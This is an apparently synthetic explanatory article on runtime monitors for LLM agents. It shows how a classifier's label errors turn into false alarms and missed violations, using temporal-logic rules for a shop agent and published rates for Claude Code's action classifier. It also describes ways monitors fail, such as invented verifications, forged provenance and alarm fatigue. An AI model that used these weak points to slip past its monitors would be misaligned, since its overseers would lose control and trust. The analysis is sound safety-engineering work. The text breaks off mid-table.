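# How monitor guarantees degrade when a learned classifier labels the events

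## What a runtime monitor guarantees and where a classifier enters

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A program called a monitor follows the system's behavior step by step, compares it with a rule written in advance, and raises an alarm when the behavior breaks the rule. A related technique, model checking, explores every behavior that a mathematical model of the system allows. A monitor checks only the current run, so it can work without a model. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, recommends monitoring particularly for black-box systems, which people can observe only from outside. Most products built on large language models (LLMs) fit that description.

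Monitors come with mathematical proofs that their alarms are correct, assuming the monitor receives a correct account of what happened. This assumption is mild for software that logs its own function calls. It is much stronger for a conversation or a camera feed, because a learned classifier has to identify the events, and classifiers make mistakes.

### From text to verdict

For example, a shop might use an LLM as its customer-service agent. The agent chats with customers and can call tools, which are functions in the shop's software that look up an order or pay out a refund. The shop has two rules. Rule A is "never disclose another customer's data", and Rule B is "no refund before identity is verified".

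Each message or tool call in the conversation is one step. At each step a labeler reads the new material, usually together with the conversation so far, and outputs which events from a fixed list have occurred. An event is anything a rule refers to that is true or false at a step; logicians call it an atomic proposition. The shop needs three events: *d* (the agent disclosed another customer's data), *v* (the agent verified the customer's identity) and *r* (the agent issued a refund). The labeler's output for one step is a set such as {*v*}, or the empty set if none of these events occurred. The sequence of steps is called the trace.

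The monitor receives only these sets, not the text. After each set it outputs a verdict on the trace so far, and other software acts on the verdict by blocking a reply, calling in a human or logging it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built such a system, called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). One version predicts violations and intervenes before they happen, for instance by sampling a new output from the model or adding a reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt. An auditor can also use the same monitor to check old logs by running it over each recorded conversation from the beginning.

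Alamdari and colleagues call the labeler a "labeling function" and define it broadly enough to include a trained classifier, a unit test, a human reviewer or an LLM with a suitable prompt. They split the work between labeler and monitor because, in their experiments, LLMs were far better at recognizing single events than at tracking patterns of events across a long log.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

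A monitor's rule must be unambiguous, so it is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL combines the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) with operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | Symbol | True at the current step if |
|---|---|---|
| next | ○*p* | *p* is true at the following step |
| until | *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that |
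| eventually | ◇*p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
| always | □*p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |

Only "next" and "until" are basic temporal operators. "Eventually *p*" (◇*p*) is shorthand for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" is shorthand for "not eventually not *p*" (¬◇¬*p*).

Rule A is then □¬*d*: at every step, no disclosure. Rule B takes more care. The obvious translation is ¬*r* U *v*, "no refund until verification". But "until" carries a promise that its second half will arrive, so this formula condemns a customer who asks about opening hours and leaves without ever proving who they are. The shop has no quarrel with that customer. The correct formula adds the harmless case:

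(¬*r* U *v*) ∨ □¬*r*

Either no refund happens until a verification does, or no refund ever happens. The same rule is shorter in past-time LTL, which some monitors use and whose operators look backward: always, if there is a refund, then there was a verification at some point up to now.

### Verdicts on an unfinished conversation

LTL defines truth for infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the steps so far. The standard answer is LTL₃, a three-valued version of the logic by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart. Its verdict is *violated* if every possible continuation of the trace breaks the rule, *satisfied* if every continuation obeys it, and *undecided* otherwise.

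For Rule A, the verdict starts as undecided and stays undecided as long as the agent complies, because the next message could always contain a disclosure. A single disclosure changes it to violated. For Rule B, verification changes the verdict to satisfied, while a refund without prior verification changes it to violated. By definition, satisfied and violated verdicts are final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that in a monitor built as a state machine, the states with output "true" or "false" are trap states, which the machine never leaves.

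A monitor can never reach a verdict on some sensible rules. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, give the classic example "every request is eventually acknowledged", or □(*request* → ◇*acknowledgment*). However long the trace, the monitor can't report a violation, because an acknowledgment may still come, or report that the rule is satisfied, because a new request may go unanswered. One remedy is a four-valued logic, RV-LTL, which replaces "undecided" with a provisional answer based on what would be true if the run stopped now.

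Rules A and B avoid this trouble because they are safety properties, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. If the verdict on a safety property is still undecided when the conversation ends, the agent has kept the rule.

### Checking by automaton and by rewriting

There are two common ways to compute these verdicts. One is to translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, each with a verdict. Three states are enough for Rule B. The machine starts in the "undecided" state. From there, a label set that contains *v* moves it to "satisfied", one that contains *r* but not *v* moves it to "violated", and any other label set leaves it undecided.

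The other method, progression, has no machine. After each step the monitor rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the trace still has to fulfill. An event that is in the current label set becomes True and one that is absent becomes False. Temporal operators split into a part about now and a part about later:

- □*p* becomes (*p*, evaluated now) ∧ □*p*
- *p* U *q* becomes (*q*, evaluated now) ∨ ((*p*, evaluated now) ∧ (*p* U *q*))

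Suppose the agent greets a customer and then, at the second step, pays out a refund with no questions asked. The label sets are ∅ and {*r*}. After the greeting, *v* is False and ¬*r* is True, so the two halves of Rule B become

¬*r* U *v*  ⟶  False ∨ (True ∧ (¬*r* U *v*))  =  ¬*r* U *v*

□¬*r*  ⟶  True ∧ □¬*r*  =  □¬*r*

and the rule is back where it started, which is right, since a greeting neither breaks it nor settles it. After the refund, ¬*r* is False:

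¬*r* U *v*  ⟶  False ∨ (False ∧ (¬*r* U *v*))  =  False

□¬*r*  ⟶  False ∧ □¬*r*  =  False

Both halves are False, so the whole rule is False and the verdict is *violated*. If the second step had been a verification, the first half would have become True ∨ (…), which is True whatever follows the "or", so the verdict would have been *satisfied* with nothing left to check.

The simplifications after each equals sign affect whether the monitor's verdicts are correct. Amjad and colleagues give the example ○*a* ∨ ○¬*a*, "at the next step *a* holds, or at the next step it does not". This is true of every trace, so the verdict should be *satisfied* before anything has happened, but a simplifier limited to step-by-step identities cannot detect that until one more step has passed. Amjad and colleagues proved that progression yields exactly the LTL₃ verdicts if the simplifier recognizes every formula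 that is always true or always false, and they checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Weaker simplifiers sometimes leave a verdict undecided when it should be settled. Alamdari and colleagues accept this, citing an argument by Bauer and Yliès Falcone that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. The problem does not arise for Rule A or Rule B.

TRAC uses progression mainly for practical reasons. The leftover formula stays readable, so an operator can see which rule broke and what remained of the others. A rule can also be added during a run without rebuilding anything.

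### The soundness theorem and its premise

A monitor is sound if its "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are never wrong. Alamdari and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that TRAC is sound for any LTL rule and any finite history of inputs and outputs if the labeling function is perfect, which they define as assigning all the relevant propositions and no incorrect ones. Under that condition, if TRAC returns *violated*, no extension of the history can satisfy the rule, and if it returns *satisfied*, no extension can violate it.

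The proof is short because it uses an older result, the soundness of progression. By this result, if the monitor has read the label sets L₁, …, Lₙ and returned *violated*, then no continuation of those sets satisfies the rule. The result covers only label sets, not text. The conclusion also holds for the conversation because the perfect labeler guarantees that the sets list exactly the events that took place.

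If the labels may be wrong, the older result still holds, but only for the labels. For example, if the labeler wrongly reports *d* at message 17 of a blameless conversation, progression correctly turns □¬*d* into False and the monitor outputs *violated*, even though the conversation contains no violation. If the labeler instead wrongly reports *v* at message 3, when the customer has only given a first name, Rule B becomes True and the monitor does not flag a refund at message 20.

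No error rate appears in the theorem, so the guarantee does not shrink in proportion to one. A labeler that errs once in a million messages fails the premise, as does one that guesses at random, and the theorem guarantees nothing in either case. The labeler that rarely errs is obviously better in practice, but saying how much better requires a different kind of statement, one that includes probabilities or explicit limits on which errors can occur.

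Soundness covers only the verdicts a monitor gives, so a sound monitor can still miss a violation by giving no verdict. If the labeler misses a real disclosure, for example, the verdict on Rule A stays undecided, which soundness allows. Completeness is the separate property that every violation raises an alarm. Monitors for rules as simple as A and B are complete too, but again only when the labels are right.

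Alamdari and colleagues list labeling errors among the limitations of their method, and they offer a variant, TRAC with Reset, partly because of noisy labels. The variant restarts from the original rule after each settled verdict, so one bad label no longer fixes the verdict permanently. However, resetting changes the meaning of some rules. With Rule B as written above, a correct verification at message 5 would produce *satisfied* and a reset, and a legitimate refund at message 12 would then count as a violation unless the agent had verified the customer again. The reset is useful for counting how often a rule fails, but it does not restore the theorem's guarantee.

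Researchers in runtime verification have long studied monitors that see only some events. In Bollig's treatment, such a monitor gives a settled verdict only if that verdict is right for every execution compatible with its observations. This assumes that the observer knows which events are hidden and sees the rest accurately. A classifier breaks the second assumption when it mislabels an event, and the monitor can't tell the wrong label from a right one.

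### Exact events and judged events

How much of this matters depends on the event. Some events are exact, meaning a program can read them directly from a record. A refund is a tool call with a name and arguments, so a program can detect it with a string comparison. Other events are judged, meaning a person or a model has to interpret language to decide whether they occurred.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a monitor can enforce when events are exact. Its system, Agent-C, checks rules over the names, arguments and outputs of tool calls and over the state of the underlying database. One of its rules for a retail agent is close to Rule B: the agent may open an order only if an earlier call successfully looked up a user by email and that user owns the order. A logic solver tests each tool call while the LLM is generating it,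 and if the call would break a rule, the LLM has to generate another. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised the share of runs that conformed to policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

The theory predicts a perfect score when the labels are exact, but the guarantee covers only the trace of tool calls. Somebody who types in another customer's email address passes the check because the lookup returns the right owner, and the benchmark's policy counts that as confirming the user. No field in the record shows whether the person typing really is the owner. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's prose, where a breach of Rule A would normally happen.

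Commercial products have started to offer the same kind of check. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for a feature of Amazon's agent platform, describes rules over a session's recorded actions. In its example, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval came back within the past hour. Such rules can fail even when the events are exact, because agents often issue several tool calls at once. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the policy language behind the feature, warned that a policy that is correct when calls run in sequence can fail when they run concurrently. AWS therefore tells developers to wait for the first action's response before sending a request that depends on it.

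An exact check also works only if the event is in the log. Kekatos, Lekidis and Basagiannis (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs from three public benchmarks through an existing monitor, MonPoly. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so a rule such as "no payment without prior approval" amounted to "flag every payment". Some runs recorded where data had come from, and rules that used this information discriminated better. But an attacker could forge it, and one planted line defeated a naive check of origins on 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

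Judged events can't be read from a field. Suppose the agent writes that a parcel went to 14 Elm Street. Whether that discloses another customer's data depends on whose address it is, and a search for known addresses would miss "it's with the family two doors down from you". Verification can also stretch over several messages, as when the agent asks for a date of birth, the customer supplies one, and the agent accepts it or doesn't. The labeler has to read the history to place the event at the right step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a system that works on this kind of material. TemporalGuard treats a conversation as a trace, maps the messages to atomic propositions and checks past-time LTL rules over the result.

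LLMs are the natural tool for such judgments, but they are "error-prone and lack formal guarantees" (Ferrando, 2025, *Watchdogs and Oracles*). Ferrando therefore wants the construction and enforcement of monitors to remain formal even where LLMs assist with other parts. That is sound advice about the monitor, but it does not make the labels more reliable.

Designers can sometimes turn a judged event into an exact one. If the shop requires its agent to verify customers through a tool that sends a code to the phone number on file, *v* becomes a tool call with a recorded result, and Rule B no longer needs a classifier. This doesn't work for Rule A, because disclosure depends on what the agent's sentences convey. In the running example, the refund is exact but verification happens in the chat, so the labeler must judge both *v* and *d*.

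### Two kinds of label error, two kinds of verdict error

A labeler can go wrong on a single event in two ways. A false positive label reports an event that did not occur. A missed event is one that occurred without the labeler reporting it. The false positive rate is the share of non-events that the labeler marks as events, and the miss rate is the share of real events that it fails to mark. A confusion matrix sets these rates out in a table with one row for each thing that can really have happened. For the shop's labeler, it looks like this:

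| In the message | Labeler reports the event | Labeler does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurred | 90% | 10% (missed event) |
| The event did not occur | 1% (false positive label) | 99% |

Each row adds up to 100%. The rates are per message, and they apply to disclosure and to verification alike.

Verdicts can also be wrong, and these errors apply to whole conversations. A false alarm is an alarm on a conversation that followed the rules, and a missed violation is a conversation that broke a rule without triggering an alarm. A conversation in the example has 50 messages, so the labeler has 50 chances to make a mistake before the shop gets one final verdict. Error rates per message and per conversation are therefore not comparable, and a figure such as "1% false positives" means little until one knows which rate it is.

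The last number is the base rate, the share of conversations that contain an actual violation. One conversation in 1,000 breaks Rule A, through a single disclosure in one message. All these figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and they don't describe any real labeler or shop.

The two label error rates have to be kept separate. In a thousand conversations, one of the 50,000 messages is a disclosure, so a labeler that never reported any disclosure would label 99.998% of messages correctly. The labeler in the table catches nine disclosures in ten but labels only 99% of messages correctly, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the useless labeler that never reports a disclosure.

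## How label errors become false alarms and missed violations

The chance of a wrong verdict depends on both the rule and the labeler. With the same error rates per message, one rule can produce mainly false alarms and another mainly missed violations. These chances are easiest to calculate if label errors are independent, meaning that the chance of an error on a message depends only on whether the event occurred there, and not on the labeler's other errors. We can then calculate them exactly from the confusion matrix. Real errors are often linked, which changes the results.

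### Error rates for each operator

In *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors*, Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues (2020) showed how to calculate a monitor's error rates from those of the detectors that feed it, so that engineers can judge a monitor before they build it. Each detector acts as the labeler for a single event.

Let *f* be the labeler's false positive rate and *m* its miss rate, and suppose for simplicity that both are the same for every event. Label errors can make a formula built from events true on the labels when it is really false, or false when it is really true. If the formula describes a violation, the first error is a false alarm and the second is a missed violation.

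Negation swaps the two errors. ¬*p* is wrongly true when the labeler misses *p*, and wrongly false when the labeler reports *p* by mistake.

"And" makes misses more common and false positives rarer. When *p* and *q* have both occurred, the labeler detects both with probability (1 − *m*)², so with a miss rate of 10%, "*p* and *q*" is wrongly evaluated as false 19% of the time. When neither has occurred, the labeler must wrongly report both to produce a false positive, which happens once in 10,000 times if its false positive rate is 1%. When only *p* has occurred, it must detect *p* and wrongly report *q*, which has a probability of 0.9%. The overall false positive rate depends on how often each of these situations arises, so it can't be calculated from the confusion matrix alone. "Or" makes false positives more common and misses rarer.

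Anthropic built a classifier for its coding agent, Claude Code, that combines two stages with "and". It checks risky actions before the agent carries them out and blocks an action only if both stages flag it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The second stage cleared about 95% of the false flags and released about 11% of the dangerous actions that reached it. Both rates moved in the expected direction, although the stages' errors are probably not independent, because both stages give the same model almost the same prompt.

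Over a limited number of steps, "always *p*" is a long "and" (*p* at step 1, and at step 2, and so on), while "eventually *p*" is a long "or", so the error that was slightly more common with two events becomes much more common with fifty.

| Formula | Comes out true by mistake | Comes out false by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| not *p* | *m* | *f* |
| *p* and *q* | *f*(1 − *m*) if one of them is true, *f*² if neither is | 1 − (1 − *m*)² |
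| *p* or *q* | 1 − (1 − *f*)² | *m*(1 − *f*) if one of them is true, *m*² if both are |
| always *p*, over *n* steps | *f*(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻¹ if *p* is false at exactly one step | 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ |
| eventually *p*, over *n* steps | 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ | *m*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ if *p* is true at exactly one step |

The entries without an "if" follow from the rules in the same team's *Supplementary Materials for Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties over Stochastic Detectors* (2020), and the entries with an "if" follow from the same reasoning. Each of the latter covers one situation, and a complete rate would have to average over all the situations.

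The table also assumes that no event appears twice in a formula. For example, "*p* or not *p*" is true whatever label *p* gets, but combining the rows for "not" and "or" would give it a positive error rate. Rule B includes refunds twice and contains an "until", so it needs a more general method.

### The underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and scans it for defects. Once a second, a detector that reads the vehicle's sonar reports that the pipeline is visible, that it is not visible, or that the answer is unknown. Two monitors use these reports:

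- The recovery monitor checks that a vehicle that has lost sight of the pipeline sees it again within *d* seconds. If it doesn't, the vehicle surfaces and a ship's crew has to fetch it.
- The following monitor checks that the pipeline stays in view for *d* + 1 readings in a row.

Both monitors raise an alarm only when they are certain of a violation. For the recovery monitor, the opening report may be "not visible" or "unknown", but each of the next *d* reports must be a definite "not visible". Let *f* be the chance that the detector reports a pipeline that isn't there, and *u* the chance that it answers "unknown" when there is no pipeline in view. Then

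missed violation rate of the recovery monitor = 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *f* − *u*)ᵈ

The following monitor raises a false alarm if the detector says "not visible" at least once while the pipeline is in view throughout. Let *m* be the chance that the detector fails to report a visible pipeline, counting "unknown" as a failure, and let *u*′ be the chance of "unknown" when the pipeline is visible. Then

false alarm rate of the following monitor = 1 − (1 − *m* + *u*′)ᵈ⁺¹

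An "unknown" makes an alarm less likely in both cases, so the recovery monitor misses more losses and the following monitor raises fewer false alarms. With *d* = 10, error rates of 10% per reading and no "unknown" reports, the recovery monitor's miss rate and the following monitor's false alarm rate are both 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 68.6%. If the detector also answered "unknown" for 5% of the readings with no pipeline, the recovery monitor would miss 82.3% of losses. If half of the detector's failures to report a visible pipeline were "unknown" instead of "not visible", the following monitor's false alarm rate would drop to 43.1%.

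The researchers ran 73 simulated missions, totaling 7.7 hours. They gave the detector random errors at a fixed rate of 10% in each direction and switched off the "unknown" reports, so the experiment didn't test the "unknown" terms in the formulas. They estimated the recovery monitor's missed violation rate in two ways. Applying the formula to the detector's labeled readings alone gave a root-mean-square error of 1.5 percentage points for deadlines between 2 and 30 seconds. Counting the monitor's own mistakes gave an error of 1.3 points. For the following monitor, both estimates were off by about 0.1 points on average. Because the researchers made the detector's errors independent, as the formulas assume, the agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show how a real sonar would behave.

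With less data, the formula usually gave the better estimate, because single readings are more plentiful than violations. Under Rule B, the shop could likewise use ordinary conversations to measure how often its labeler reports a verification that never happened, without waiting for the agent to make an unverified refund.

The researchers had not expected error rates this high. With a ten-second deadline, the recovery monitor would overlook about two losses in three. Reducing the detector's false positive rate from 10% to 1% would bring the missed violation rate down to 10.5% by their formula. (Their discussion prints a fall from 65.1% to 9.6%, which corresponds to ten readings instead of the formula's eleven.)

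They also suggest changing the rule, for instance by counting the pipeline as lost if it was not visible for two out of three seconds. If the pipeline is out of view for three readings and each is wrong 10% of the time, a monitor that needs all three to be right misses the loss 27.1% of the time, while one that needs any two misses it 2.8% of the time. However, the two-reading rule also raises the probability of a false alarm from 0.1% to 2.8% when the pipeline is in view for all three readings.

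### Rule A: no disclosure

A conversation violates Rule A if a disclosure eventually happens, so the last row of the operator table applies, with *n* = 50 messages. In a clean conversation, the labeler has to get all 50 messages right to avoid a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

A labeler that correctly labels 99% of harmless messages therefore raises a false alarm in two out of five clean conversations. In a clean conversation of 100 messages, the probability of a false alarm would be 63.4%.

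Now take a conversation with a single disclosure. The monitor misses the violation if the labeler misses the disclosure and also makes no false positive on the other 49 messages:

0.1 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 6.1%

This is lower than the labeler's miss rate of 10%, but only because some alarms fire on the wrong message. In 3.9% of these conversations, the labeler overlooks the disclosure and wrongly flags something else. The monitor's verdict of *violated* is then correct by luck, and a reviewer who opens the flagged message will find nothing wrong with it. Even when the labeler catches the disclosure, a false positive may have already triggered the alarm. The chance of this is 38.9% if the disclosure is in message 50.

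To keep false alarms below 1% of clean conversations, the shop would need a false positive rate of at most

1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.02% per message

or one mistake in about 5,000 harmless messages. This is fifty times better than the labeler in the example. Removing the false positives also removes the lucky alarms, so the share of missed violations would rise from 6.1% to 9.9% even if the labeler caught as many disclosures as before. In practice it would probably catch fewer, because a stricter threshold for reporting an event usually means more misses.

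### Rule B: no refund before verification

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes the rule "Refund only after a policy check", which has the same formula as Rule B. Both events in that rule are exact tool calls, whereas the shop's labeler has to infer verification from the chat.

Suppose that the agent issues a refund at step 20, after 19 messages. If the agent never verified the customer, the monitor should raise an alarm. It won't if the labeler has wrongly reported a verification in any of the 19 messages, which happens with probability

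1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17.4%

If the agent did verify the customer, in one of the 19 messages, the refund is legitimate. The monitor raises a false alarm if the labeler misses the verification and doesn't invent one in the other 18 messages:

0.1 × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 8.3%

Under Rule B, longer conversations lead to more missed violations, rather than more false alarms as they did under Rule A. With 49 messages before the refund instead of 19, the monitor would miss 38.9% of unverified refunds, while false alarms on verified ones would fall to 6.2%.

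The two label errors have therefore swapped roles:

| Event | Effect of a false positive label | Effect of a missed event |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Rule A) | False alarm, in 39.5% of clean conversations | Missed violation, in 6.1% of conversations with one disclosure |
| Verification (Rule B) | Missed violation, for 17.4% of unverified refunds | False alarm, for 8.3% of refunds after one verification |

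An event's row depends on whether it has a "not" in front of it once the rule is rewritten so that every "not" stands directly in front of an event. In Rule A, *d* has a "not" in front of it, so reporting a disclosure can only make the rule harder to satisfy. In Rule B, *v* has none, so reporting a verification can only make the rule easier to satisfy. Some events appear both with and without a "not", as in the rule "transfer the customer to a human if and only if the customer asks for one", where either label error can cause either verdict error.

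Instructing the labeler to report an event when in doubt makes missed violations less likely if the event is a disclosure, but more likely if it is a verification. A labeler that handles both therefore needs a separate instruction or threshold for each.

### Tracking the true state and the reported state together

A more general method works for any rule that an automaton can check, including rules with "until" or repeated events. It runs two copies of the automaton, one on the true events and one on the labels. At each step, it calculates the probability of every pair of states (*s*, *ŝ*), where *s* is the true state and *ŝ* is the monitor's state.

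Both copies start in the same state. Let *L* be the set of events that really occur at a step and *L̂* the set that the labeler reports. The probability of each new pair (*s*′, *ŝ*′) is

Pₜ₊₁(*s*′, *ŝ*′) = Σ Pₜ(*s*, *ŝ*) × Pr(*L* | *s*) × Pr(*L̂* | *L*)

The sum covers every pair (*L*, *L̂*) in which *L* takes the automaton from *s* to *s*′ and *L̂* takes it from *ŝ* to *ŝ*′. The confusion matrix gives Pr(*L̂* | *L*). The term Pr(*L* | *s*) describes how the agent behaves and must be estimated or assumed.

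For Rule B, suppose that the agent verifies the customer only once and that, until it has done so, each message has a 10% chance of being the verification. Both copies start as undecided. After one message there are four possibilities:

- The agent doesn't verify the customer and the labeler reports nothing (0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%).
- The agent doesn't verify the customer but the labeler reports a verification (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%).
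- The agent verifies the customer and the labeler misses it (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%).
- The agent verifies the customer and the labeler reports it (0.1 × 0.9 = 9%).

Repeating the calculation for 19 messages gives the probabilities just before the refund:

| True state | Monitor's state | Probability | Result of a refund at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | 11.2% | Correct alarm |
| Undecided | Satisfied | 2.3% | Missed violation |
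| Satisfied | Undecided | 7.2% | False alarm |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 79.3% | Correctly no alarm |

These figures agree with the direct calculation. The agent hasn't verified the customer in 13.5% of cases, and the monitor misses 17.4% of those. The table also shows that 61% of the monitor's alarms are real, which can't be calculated from the two error rates alone because it also depends on how often the agent skips verification.

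The calculation stays small for simple rules, since an automaton with three states has only nine pairs of states. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) takes a related approach. It uses a classifier's error rates to build a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and then computes the probability that the whole system satisfies a temporal formula.

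### Errors in the monitor's memory

The automaton's state is the monitor's only memory of the conversation. Each new state depends on the previous one, so a wrong state leads to further wrong states. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes the same problem in robots that learn by trial and error, where an automaton tracks how much of a task the robot has completed. In the paper's example, the robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If the robot digs up pyrite and labels it as gold, the automaton records that the robot has the gold, and every later step starts from that mistake.

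How long an error lasts depends on the rule. Under Rule B, the effect of an invented verification is permanent because *satisfied* is a final verdict. After a missed verification, the monitor stays undecided until the labeler reports a verification. That report returns the monitor to the correct state, even if the report is itself a mistake.

Designers can limit the damage by writing rules that count only recent events. The AWS example rule allows a sale only if an approval came back within the past hour. The shop could similarly require a verification within the ten messages before a refund. An invented verification would then expire after ten messages, and the monitor would miss 9.6% of completely unverified refunds at step 20 instead of 17.4%. However, customers who verified their identity early in a long conversation would have to do so again.

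Resetting the monitor after each verdict, as TRAC with Reset does, lets it catch violations that come after a false alarm. Without a reset, a monitor for Rule A can raise only one alarm per conversation. If the only disclosure comes in message 50, the chance that this message triggers the alarm is 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 55%. With a reset, the disclosure triggers an alarm 90% of the time, regardless of any earlier alarms. The share of clean conversations with at least one false alarm is still 39.5%, but some now have several, and the average is 0.5 false alarms per clean conversation.

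Resetting works less well for Rule B, where a reset after *satisfied* makes the monitor flag legitimate refunds. Resetting only after *violated* avoids this, but it doesn't restore a verification that the labeler missed. One missed verification can therefore cause three false alarms if the customer receives three legitimate refunds.

Claude Code also continues after an alarm. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic explains that a false positive therefore leads to a single retry, whereas ending the session at every block would be a serious problem in long tasks, even with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

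### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

The shop's staff see only the alarms, so they need to know how many of them are real. This is the alarm precision, and it depends on the base rate. Let *b* be the base rate, *D* the share of violating conversations that trigger an alarm, and *F* the share of clean conversations that trigger one. Then

alarm precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

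Under Rule A, one conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure, or 100 out of 100,000. The monitor flags about 94 of those 100, but it also flags about 39,460 of the 99,900 clean conversations, so only about one alarm in 420 is real.

Catching more disclosures would barely change this. Even if the labeler never missed one, about one alarm in 396 would be real. Reducing false positives would help far more. At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.02% per message, about one alarm in 12 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the labeler could make only about one false positive in 55,000 messages. Rule B has the same problem when unverified refunds are rare. If one refund in 1,000 were unverified, instead of the 13.5% in the worked example, the share of real alarms would fall from 61% to about 1%.

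Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so two records in 100,000 are part of an intrusion. Even if the software catches all of these, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real when it flags one innocent record in 100,000, and only about 2% are real when it flags one innocent record in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how well such a system can work.

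The argument also applies to single labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When the sensor reports a machine, the probability that one is there is only 65%.

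Low precision also affects the people who respond to alarms. In the journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson took research on power station and factory operators to suggest that most would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and approved its actions one by one. The company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Permission requests resemble alarms in that people must check a long series of harmless items for a rare dangerous one.

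One response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. In a simple version, the shop's monitor would raise an alarm only at the second disclosure label in a conversation. False alarms would fall from 39.5% to 8.9% of clean conversations. But a conversation with a single disclosure would usually also need a false positive to reach two labels, so the monitor would catch only 36% of these conversations. One alarm in 250 would be real. Waiting is more useful against repeated violations.

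The shop's error rates are invented, but the published rates for Claude Code's classifier lead to a similar result. Its false positive rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Its miss rate of 17% is much less certain, because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and, in the August 2026 study, 11% of the dangerous commands the company had shown the testers. All of these are rates per action, and Anthropic measured them on its own product.

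Error rates also depend heavily on the test material. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of a stress test, gives a miss rate of 81.0% and a false positive rate of 19.8%. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use.

If the shop's labeler had error rates of 0.4% and 17% per message, the monitor for Rule A would still raise a false alarm on 18.2% of clean conversations, and only about one alarm in 210 would be real. Anthropic can accept many false blocks because the agent handles most of them by trying something else. The shop could also accept many false alarms if they made the agent rewrite its reply, but not if an employee had to read every flagged conversation.

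## When label errors are not independent

The 39.5% false alarm rate for Rule A assumes that a mistake on one message makes a mistake on the next no more likely. A language model that labels a whole conversation will probably break this assumption, for several reasons:

- Wording recurs. If the agent ends every message with "we'll post updates to the address on file" and the labeler mistakes this for a disclosure, it will do so in every message.
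- The labeler rereads the history. A gift recipient's name in message 3 is still part of the input at message 40 and can cause another error there.
- Some topics are confusing from start to finish. A customer who is sending presents to six relatives mentions many names and addresses that look like other customers' data.
- The prompt may define the event badly. If it doesn't say whether a spouse on a shared account counts as "another customer", the labeler may be wrong whenever a spouse comes up.

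An average error rate does not reveal such clusters. Suppose one conversation in ten is on a confusing topic, and the labeler wrongly flags 9.1% of messages there but only 0.1% elsewhere. Its overall false positive rate is still 1% per message, but the monitor now raises a false alarm in 99% of the confusing conversations and 4.9% of the others, or 14.3% overall. About seven in ten false alarms come from the confusing topic, and a clearer prompt might prevent them.

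### The range of possible false alarm rates

A clean conversation of 50 messages contains 0.5 false positive labels on average, however the errors are linked. The links only affect how those labels are spread over conversations:

| False positives within a conversation | Clean conversations with a false alarm | False positives in each of these |
|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 1% | 50 |
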